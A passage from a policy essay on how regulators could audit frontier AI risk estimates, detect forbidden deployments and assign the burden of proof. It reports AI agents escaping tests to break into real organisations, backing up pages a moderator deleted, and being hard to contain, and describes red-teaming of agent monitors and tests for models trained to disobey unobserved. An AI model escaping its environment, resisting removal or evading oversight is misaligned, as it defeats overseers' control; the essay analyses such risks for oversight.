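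METR and Anthropic may also disagree more than it appears. Both called the overall risk "low", but a developer could use that word to mean 1 in 100,000 and a reviewer could use it to mean 1 in 1,000.

### Access on the developer's terms

Few people can check METR's November findings, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. METR had negotiated the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceding that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to develop AI faster, which would make the danger worse.

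That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public and from competitors, but not from a regulator bound by secrecy. Tax inspectors, for example, read company accounts that they are not allowed to publish. Developers also worry about leaks from evaluators, with some cause. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A law that gave auditors deep access would also need to regulate their security.

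METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than most auditors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. But it can do these evaluations only with the developers' permission. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, and that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. An evaluator that might lose its access has much the same reason to soften its criticism as one that might lose its fee. METR's criticisms in May and November are evidence that it has not softened them too much so far, but a law would also have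 to work with less principled evaluators.

The terms of outside assessments have been changing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed how several companies used AI internally, and none of the companies had the right to approve the publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement but acknowledged that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff employee-like access to its premises and researchers.

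Outside scrutiny has already exposed problems that the companies had missed. In separate three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both. An outside review also led Anthropic to discover the fourth of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Only when it was gathering records to share with METR, which had not yet read any of them, did it notice that it had overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth.

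### How to audit a risk estimate

Suppose a regulator asks an auditor to check the developer's figure of 1 in 100,000. The auditor would first check whether the developer tested the same model it wants to deploy. The two can differ even when nobody is hiding anything. METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2's underlying model that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, so METR's results could not be applied directly to the product. The auditor would also need to check that the safeguards match, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards.

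The auditor would then rerun some of the tests without telling the developer in advance which ones. If the model scores much higher when the auditor gives it more time or better tools, the developer's tests understated the danger. If the scores match, the developer reported its results accurately, but both sets of tests may have the same weaknesses.

The auditor next checks the raw records. Suppose the developer reports that 3,000 hired attackers each tried to defeat the safeguards and three succeeded, so the safeguards failed 1 time in 1,000. In the invented case, the model becomes illegal if they fail more than 1 time in 100. To hide an illegal failure rate, the developer would have to record about 30 successful attacks as unsuccessful. If the auditor picks 300 of the 3,000 records at random and reads them closely, the chance of missing all 30 is about 0.9^30, or 4%, so the auditor has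 a 96% chance of catching a lie big enough to change the verdict. If the developer had mislabelled only three attacks, the chance of catching any of them would be 27%, but a lie that small would not make an illegal model look legal.

This works only if the developer hands over all the records and the auditor chooses which ones to read. A developer that ran 6,000 attacks and handed over only the half with the better results could easily pass the check. Computing bills, records of payments to testers and interviews with staff would help reveal the missing attacks. Staff may also know about abandoned tests, ignored warnings or colleagues who disagreed with the final figure. METR's complaints about the staff survey suggest that interviews are more useful for finding out what happened than for estimating risk.

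The auditor also has to challenge the assumptions. The invented developer's records are accurate, but its estimate fails because it treated an attacker's whole campaign as a single request. An auditor who checked only the records would have missed this. Auditors can't look up the right value for other assumptions, such as the 10 serious attempts a year. The best they can do is show the regulator how the estimate changes if the number is 3 or 100, and how small a change in that number would push the estimate over the threshold.

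Last, the auditor publishes a signed opinion. It should give the auditor's own estimate as a number with a range, state what the auditor did not see, and disclose any changes the developer asked for. The signature matters because it puts the signer's reputation at risk if later evidence discredits the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues describe a fuller version of such an audit in their paper, which is closely associated with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one product can miss a danger elsewhere. The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms are an example of such a danger.

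Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest involves continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones, and they acknowledge that the technology for the highest levels is not ready. A high level does not mean that a model is safe, because an audit could also establish with great confidence that it is dangerous.

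A deployment ban probably needs more than the first level. Companies that invite an auditor in have little reason to deceive it, since they could have refused. Under a ban, an unfavorable finding could cost a company billions of dollars, so the auditor has to allow for deliberate deception. The auditor's honesty also matters more, because the company has more reason to offer a bribe.

### Do paid auditors tell the truth?

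The best evidence comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports the plant's emissions to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives would make these auditors more honest, in a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

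Plants in Gujarat paid an average of about $480 for an audit that cost around $800 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors didn't take all the measurements, even though the rules already looked strict. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, and they could lose it for filing false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

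The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them.

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer choose one.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
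- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of those plants too, without telling the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, one of the main air pollutants, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors had apparently learned that a reading just inside the limit attracts no attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

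The four changes cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing the auditors with better people. Some cheating continued. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings under the new system fell just inside the limit, when the engineers' readings implied that only 14% should have. The plants' average pollution still fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the improvement at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to find out.

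Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They have some evidence, though not from the randomisation, that linking pay to accuracy helped separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will get more work, whatever the engineers find. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. An auditor who is assigned at random but paid too little to do the measurements will have to make them up.

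The experiment concerned small and medium-sized plants in one Indian state, and its results may not carry over to AI companies. The auditors there also falsified measurements that anyone with the right equipment could repeat. A second auditor of an AI model could repeat only some of the measurements behind the risk estimate, such as how often the safeguards fail.

It may be possible to test whether auditors look carefully and report honestly without knowing the true risk. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the inspector reports the change. An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer to plant a known weakness in a test copy of its safeguards, or a false result among its records. An auditor who failed to report it would lose pay or a licence. The developer would have to keep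 the secret from its own auditor, which is easier if the developer did not choose that auditor.

### What the current proposals include

Six AI companies have agreed to outside audits. Chief executives or other leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord says each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

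The accord has no rule on who picks the auditor or what standard the auditor applies. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will help write the standards they are audited against. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, whereas even under Gujarat's old system, auditors had to send their findings to the regulator. The accord includes none of the four changes from the Gujarat experiment. It also creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

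The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require independent audits and have the Commerce Department license evaluators. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and would also require incident reports and continuing safety assessments. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, and the threat of losing a licence may deter some dishonest ones. But Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and they passed plants that were breaking the rules. If developers can choose among licensed evaluators and pay them directly, the most lenient evaluator is likely to get the most work. Random assignment, central payment and repeat tests could be added to a licensing system, but none of them appears in Crowell & Moring's account of the bill.

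A Senate bill for an AI Safety Board would have relied less on private auditors by giving a public body access to a model 45 days before release, but opponents blocked the bill. Government staff do not compete for a developer's business, so they would not have the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment was meant to fix. However, 45 days might have been too short, since four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on one section of one company's risk report.

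The European Commission has the strongest audit powers in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work, so the developer does not choose its examiner. But the Act does not require the Commission to examine every model before release, and its evaluators would check compliance with the Act's obligations, which include no numerical limit on the chance of mass death. New York's legislation once required developers to hire an outside auditor, but the version that takes effect in January 2027 does not.

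Gujarat's main lesson would be cheap to adopt. Developers could pay a levy into a public fund, and the regulator could use it to pay evaluators assigned at random. But there may not be enough evaluators. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms for a few hundred plants, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of those have worked with the same developers for years. Random assignment would make little difference if the regulator had only two evaluators to choose from.

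Random assignment would also create a new problem for a ban with a numerical risk limit. Two competent and honest evaluators could estimate the hypothetical model's risk at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the regulator assigned one of them at random, the model's legality would depend on which one was chosen. Assigning both would at least reveal the disagreement, but the regulator would then need a rule for settling it.

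## Detecting a forbidden deployment

Suppose the developer in the invented case accepts the reviewer's estimate of 1 in 1,000. That risk is ten times the limit, so nobody may deploy the model. The regulator still has to find out whether anybody is using it, and some kinds of use are much harder to detect than others.

### Five ways a model can come into use

A public release is the easiest kind of deployment to detect, because the developer has to tell customers about it. An inspector can open an account and try the product. But the inspector sees only a product name, and a company could run a forbidden model under the name of an approved one.

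A developer can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The regulator can prove this by downloading the file, but can't undo it, because people will keep copies and run them on their own computers. If the law forbids only the release, the developer is the only offender and is easy to identify, but if it also forbids use, there may be thousands of offenders, most of them unknown to the regulator.

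When a developer uses a model only inside its own company, there are no customers to ask about it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests.

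A developer might get a model approved and then train it further. The developer can also make an approved model more dangerous without changing the weights, by removing its filters or connecting it to laboratory equipment, so checking the weights is not enough.

In the last case, a test reaches the outside world by mistake, as happened in the breakouts of 2026. The developers thought they were testing their models, but the models broke into real organisations.

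Regulators learned of the main breakouts from the companies. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public. Outsiders can sometimes find such activity too. Euronext's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* describes how researchers traced undisclosed activity by OpenAI's agents on a public website. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup copies. The researchers also found that the agents had tried to tamper with the site itself, though OpenAI disputed that this was a hacking attempt. The researchers could find all this because the agents had left messages where anyone could read them, which a model that works only on a company's own servers does not do.

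### Was it a deployment or a test?

A company accused of a forbidden deployment may admit that the model was running but argue that the law doesn't cover what the model was doing. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would leave room for that defence. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

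The bill might not have applied to that attack. It covers only companies that offer the system to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. It also counts only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists as an open question whether the bill would cover such a case.

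A government lawyer could argue that an environment a model can break out of is not the "controlled environment" in the bill's definition of red-teaming. The company could reply that its exercise was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so it could extend the law to internal models. But it could not remove the exception for tests, because it could not change the definition of an incident.

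To be covered by the bill, a company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Read literally, this condition could exempt a new model during its first year on sale, unless the department counted income from earlier versions.

After a shutdown order, the department would have to confirm by audit, on-site inspection or other means that the company had obeyed. This would be much easier than finding a secret deployment, because the inspectors would already know which system to look for and who runs it.

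Lawyers disagree about a similar exception in the European Union's AI Act. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service, and it separately exempts systems and models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers reply that the Act covers only models already on the market, regardless of how much damage an unreleased model does.

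*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption for testing does not cover tests "in real-world conditions". That phrase refers to temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. An accidental breakout isn't obviously such a trial, so the exclusion may help the Commission less than it seems to.

The Commission may have another way to pursue these cases. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, and could treat the breakouts as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Pistillo notes that developers of the most powerful models covered by the Act must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. On this argument, the Commission would not have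 to show that a company had deployed the escaped model, though it might still have to show that the Act covers a model the company never sold.

Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), the office's first requests to developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. An inspector can test that directly, however the law defines "deployment".

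Pistillo argues that the Act mostly applies to ordinary internal use. The Act defines putting a system into service as including supply "for own use in the Union", so a company's European staff could count as users. Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Research aimed at a product is a separate category in that law and can take place in a full-scale factory. By the same reasoning, the Act would exempt a small model that researchers train to study deception, but not one that helps engineers build the company's next product.

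Distinguishing testing from deployment by purpose is sensible, but it forces the inspector to establish why people were using the model. A deployment ban would be easier to check if it counted a model as deployed whenever staff rely on its output for anything except evaluating it, or whenever it can reach computers outside the test. Work records would help show whether staff rely on the output, and network connections would help show what the model can reach. However, a developer could break this law through a configuration error, and might respond by testing less. Legislators could reduce that danger by setting a much lower penalty for accidents that a developer reports promptly.

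### Checking which model is running

Once inspectors know where a company runs its models, they need to confirm that the answers come from the approved model. Engineers have several ways to check this, but none is sufficient alone.

| Check | What it can show | What the verifier may learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the weights | A file is the approved model | Almost nothing | Ready |
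| Comparison of answers | A product behaves like the approved model | Only what customers can see | Usable, but imprecise |
| Recomputing outputs | Recorded answers came from the approved model | Weights and private conversations, unless a secure computer shields them | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Attestation by secure chips | Which code and weights a chip loaded | Little, if the design works | Early versions exist, but states might defeat them |
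| Network taps and power meters | The chips' activity matches the declared work | The size and timing of the company's projects | Mostly unbuilt or untested |

A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. A regulator could record the hash when it approves a model and later compare it with the hash of the file on the company's servers. A match would prove that the company has the approved file, but the company could keep that file for inspectors and run a different model to answer customers.

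An inspector can look from outside for signs that a company has replaced an approved model with a different one. The inspector sends the same unusual questions to the product and to a copy of the approved model, then compares the answers statistically. This needs no access to the company's computers, but it works only on models that outsiders can use. A harmless update may change the answers enough to look like a replacement, and a company that recognised the inspector's questions could send them to the approved model.

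To recompute outputs, the inspector runs a random sample of the company's recorded requests through the approved model again and compares the results with the recorded answers. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the company must also record the number that started its random number generator. Even then, chips may add the same figures in a different order and round them slightly differently, which can change one word and then everything after it. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control these differences.

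The inspector also needs somewhere to run the model. The company could rig the result if it supplied the computer, but using the inspector's computer would mean handing over the company's most valuable file. Scher and Thiergart discuss a data centre that both sides trust to keep information secure, but admit that this is "a tall order". A company might also forge records to pass the check.

In attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of what it has loaded, so the inspector needs to trust the chip but not its owner. Nvidia already sells chips with a feature, Confidential Computing, that can keep both the model and the test private while running only code that both sides have approved. Baker and colleagues think built-in features like this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements, and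 a hostile supplier could tamper with the chip before delivery. A regulator checking a domestic company might accept these risks, but a rival government probably would not.

Network taps and power meters are separate from the chips, so inspectors could add some of them to chips that data centres already own. A tap copies the data that chips send one another and checks whether it fits the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in less than two years. A power meter shows only how hard the chips are working, but inspectors can use it for compute accounting, which means adding up the declared work and looking for activity that it doesn't explain.

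Some proposals for stopping the training of dangerous models would do little to stop their use. One of the most practical is to restrict the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with other chips. Such a group could not efficiently train a huge model together with other groups, but it could still run a model that answers written questions, and a deployment ban has to detect that kind of use.

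Most of these tools are not ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though inspectors with physical access could often work without those methods. A year later, Baker and colleagues still expected that cheaters could get around the chip-based and external devices until there was substantial progress.

### What 300 random checks can catch

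If a company secretly uses a forbidden model for 1% of its outputs, and an inspector recomputes outputs chosen at random, each check has a 99% chance of picking a permitted output. The chance that 300 checks all pick permitted outputs is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching at least one forbidden output. That chance is almost the same whether the company produced a million outputs or a billion.

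The number of outputs an inspector must check depends on the share that the forbidden model produces. If it produces 1 in 10,000, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of catching it, and the inspector needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A company with millions of customers could let a hundred employees use a forbidden model and stay well below that share, so the inspector should sample internal use separately. If the model handles 1% of the employees' requests, checking 300 employee requests gives about a 95% chance of catching it.

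The checks also have to be reliable. If each check detects a forbidden output only half the time, the chance of catching the company falls to 78%, and the inspector needs about 600 checks to raise it back to 95%.

False alarms may be a bigger problem. Suppose rounding differences make 1% of honest outputs fail the check. An honest company would then have about three failures in a sample of 300 outputs, and the cheating company about six. But an honest company would have six or more failures about 8% of the time, so six failures wouldn't be enough to fairly accuse a company of cheating. The inspector would need to investigate each failure or take a larger sample.

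Like an audit of test records, sampling a model's outputs works only if the records are complete and accurate. If the forbidden model runs on a computer that inspectors don't know about, its outputs won't be in the records, and no amount of checking those records will find them.

### Hidden computers and people who know about them

Hiding a deployment can take far less equipment than hiding the training of a new model. Suppose a company has a data centre with 10,000 chips, and inspectors can account for the chips' total computing time over a month only to within 2%. The company could use the equivalent of 200 chips running all month without the inspectors noticing. If one copy of the forbidden model needs 16 chips, the company could run 12 copies.

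Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect activity on the scale of a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months. They include the mass deployment of frontier models but deliberately leave out smaller activities. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors could make secret training as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air-traffic control. That may be right about training, but 12 copies of a finished model would be much less conspicuous than a large training run.

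Scher and Thiergart would look for undeclared data centres by tracking AI chips instead of searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, visit the data centres that buy them and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Inspectors could also work out roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast enough reply shows that the chip is near the server. Smugglers could still divert some chips, and inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies bought before the counting began.

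Keeping track of the model itself is much harder. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a one-terabyte drive that an employee could carry in a pocket. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre and closely monitoring everything that happens there. If a copy gets out, this monitoring will not detect how anyone uses it.

Human sources can fill some of these gaps. An employee may know that colleagues are using an unapproved model even when the computers' records show no sign of it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower schemes and staff interviews relatively simple, with plenty of precedent. They also expect governments to use their intelligence agencies. The European Commission has launched a tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. In the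 United States, an AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in a House committee since May 2025.

Whistleblowers are most useful when many people know about a forbidden deployment. Suppose each of these people has a 3% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. If five people know, it is about 14%. If a company gave a forbidden model to its whole workforce, somebody would very likely report it, but a small, loyal team might keep it secret for years. The team members' decisions to report are also unlikely to be independent, because a company would choose them partly for their loyalty.

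### What rival states would accept

A regulator can order a domestic company to admit inspectors and punish it for refusing. Governments can inspect one another only by agreement, and three earlier attempts at such agreements suggest what one on AI would need.

Nuclear safeguards have the clearest detection targets. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb, before a state could turn it into a weapon. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within a month. The goal is three months for plutonium still in spent reactor fuel, because a state would first have to extract it, and about a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency can therefore decide how often to visit each site based on the material there.

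An AI agreement could set similar goals, such as a 95% chance of detecting 100 copies of a forbidden model within a week. But the nuclear deadlines are based on how long it takes to make a bomb, and someone who copies a finished model's weights to suitable computers can start using it the same day. The inspectors' deadline would have to depend on how quickly the running model could do serious harm, which is part of what the developer and the reviewer can't agree on.

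The IAEA also learned not to rely on what states declare. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme, whose extent became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider rights to look for undeclared activity in countries that agreed to them. Similarly, an AI inspectorate that recomputed outputs at every declared data centre could miss a forbidden system running at an undeclared one.

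In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites. According to Daley's August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. They also disagreed about how inspections would work, among other things, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

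Neither number came from a calculation of how many inspections would be enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that sensors picked up 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Seven random inspections would have a 7% chance of finding it, and three would have a 3% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but governments still had to decide how much risk of missing a test to accept. They would face the same decision over AI, even if engineers could tell them the exact chance that 300 checks would find a forbidden deployment.

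The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the closest parallel to a ban that exempts research. It allows countries to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines, but only in types and quantities that those purposes justify. The convention has no standing inspection system. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why one would be difficult. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector checking its use may see valuable commercial secrets. Negotiations to add inspections failed partly over commercial confidentiality, defence research and export controls.

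The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from scientists who defected, which supports the case for whistleblowers. But the programme had been running for well over a decade before the most important defectors left. An inspector who finds a fermenter can't tell from the equipment alone whether it is used for weapons or for permitted work, and one who finds an AI model running in a laboratory would have much the same difficulty telling whether the staff are testing it or deploying it.

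Daley argues that better monitoring also exposes more secrets, so it will not simply remove these obstacles. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all large training runs in advance. Confirming that a run stayed within its limit might require information about chips, network traffic and the work itself. A rival could use this information to learn how fast the country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

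Even if inspectors see only simple reports that a data centre is complying, a long series of these reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments. A rival could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and power use, and store everything until better AI was available to analyse it. If governments hide more, they leave more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Daley proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what the inspectors have kept. Daley admits it is still conjecture whether anyone can do this against a determined state.

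The argument applies at least as strongly to deployment. Records of a training run show what a country is building, while records of use could show what its armed forces and intelligence agencies are asking AI systems. A government might let foreigners recompute answers from a public chatbot, but it would almost certainly not give them a random sample of its intelligence agencies' questions. Still, some disputes over secrecy have been resolved. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in its 1987 missile treaty with the United States, 24 years after it had haggled over whether to allow three inspections or seven. By then, political leaders had changed their minds about how much intrusion an agreement was worth.

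### When use is easier to check than risk

Detecting a forbidden model in a public product or a large commercial service is far easier than estimating the model's risk. A few hundred reliable checks can detect a model that produces 1% of the outputs, whereas confirming that a model was within the invented law's limit by waiting for disasters would take about 30,000 years. Publishing a model's weights is also easy to prove, although nobody could then trace everyone who runs them. Inspectors should be able to detect a model used throughout a large company if they can read the company's records and interview staff.

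A small team, an individual with downloaded weights or a foreign military can be much harder to catch. A regulator might then have good evidence that a model is too dangerous to deploy but not know whether anyone is using it.

A model's risk also depends on who can use it. The reviewer's estimate of 1 in 1,000 assumes that 10 groups a year will try to misuse the model. If the developer restricted it to a dozen screened employees, serious attempts might fall to one every ten years, and the same calculation would give a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 a year. A developer caught using the model internally could therefore argue that this use was legal even though a public release would not be. The regulator would still have to add to this estimate the chance that the model itself would act against the employees.

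## Who decides a dispute, and with what burden of proof

Suppose the regulator knows exactly which model the developer wants to deploy and who will use it, but the developer puts the yearly chance of mass death at 1 in 100,000 and the reviewer puts it at 1 in 1,000. No test before release will resolve the disagreement, but someone still has to decide whether to allow deployment. Lawyers have long had rules for cases that the evidence cannot settle. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how sure the decision-maker has to be.

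If the official in charge finds the two experts equally convincing, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer may not deploy if it has to prove that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, but it may deploy if the government has to prove that the risk is above 1 in 10,000.

The standard of proof can matter as much as who bears the burden. American civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, but a law could demand 95% confidence.

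| Official's confidence that the risk is below the limit | Developer must prove it is below, with 95% confidence | Developer must prove it is below, more likely than not | Government must prove it is above, more likely than not | Government must prove it is above, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 90% | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
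| 50% | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10% | Barred | Barred | Barred | Allowed |

The second row describes the official who was 90% confident in the developer's figure. Moving the burden from the government to the developer would change this official's decision only if the law also demanded more than 90% confidence. A 95% standard makes sense if wrongly allowing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as wrongly barring a safe one, because at 95% confidence the two expected losses are equal (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1).

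The ordinary civil standard also determines, perhaps by accident, whether the limit applies to the mean or the median. This official's mean estimate was slightly over the limit of 1 in 10,000, but they think there is a 90% chance that the true figure is under it. A court that asked whether the true figure was more likely to be above or below the limit would in effect use the median, and would allow the model.

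### Making the developer prove safety

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that the developer should bear the burden of proof. Regulators would set a maximum probability for each kind of risk that concerns them, and a developer would have to show that its activities stay below every maximum. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 each for biological weapons made with AI and for AI systems escaping human control, with no time period given. If these were yearly limits, the developer in the invented case would fail, because its own estimate of exactly 1 in 100,000 is not below the limit.

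Under this approach, a developer's poor understanding of its system counts against it. Wasil and colleagues treat this as a source of risk in itself, so they would ask for evidence about a model's internals and training as well as its behaviour. In one test they propose, the developer receives perhaps 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs. Testers have trained an unknown number of them to disobey whenever the overseer seems inattentive. The developer must identify those models by examining their internals. A developer that can't do this has not shown that its own model is safe, even if the model has never misbehaved.

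There is a good case for placing the burden of proof on the developer, which holds most of the evidence, can gather more, and earns the profits, while the public bears much of the risk. Makers of reactors and airliners already have to satisfy a regulator before their products can operate. *Taking control* (2023) says that AI companies' own policies often reverse the burden by letting development continue until tests reveal a dangerous ability.

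This rule risks barring safe models, possibly all of them. *Taking control* concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". If nobody can meet the burden, the numerical limit is irrelevant, because a model with a true risk of 1 in a billion would be as illegal as one with a risk of 1 in 10. Campaigners who want a halt would accept that result, but legislators who vote for a limit of 1 in 10,000 may not realise that it could ban every model.

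*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the rule could instead encourage developers to release models in phases. In the invented case, the developer might be able to prove that releasing the model to a dozen screened employees was within the limit, then cite the record of that release to argue for a larger one. This works only if the government has staff who can judge how strong a safety case is.

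### Making the government prove danger

Anthropic has said for some time that governments should be able to stop dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei argued for this in an essay on 10 June. The company later showed members of Congress a draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October. The bill would make this power hard to use.

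Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people.

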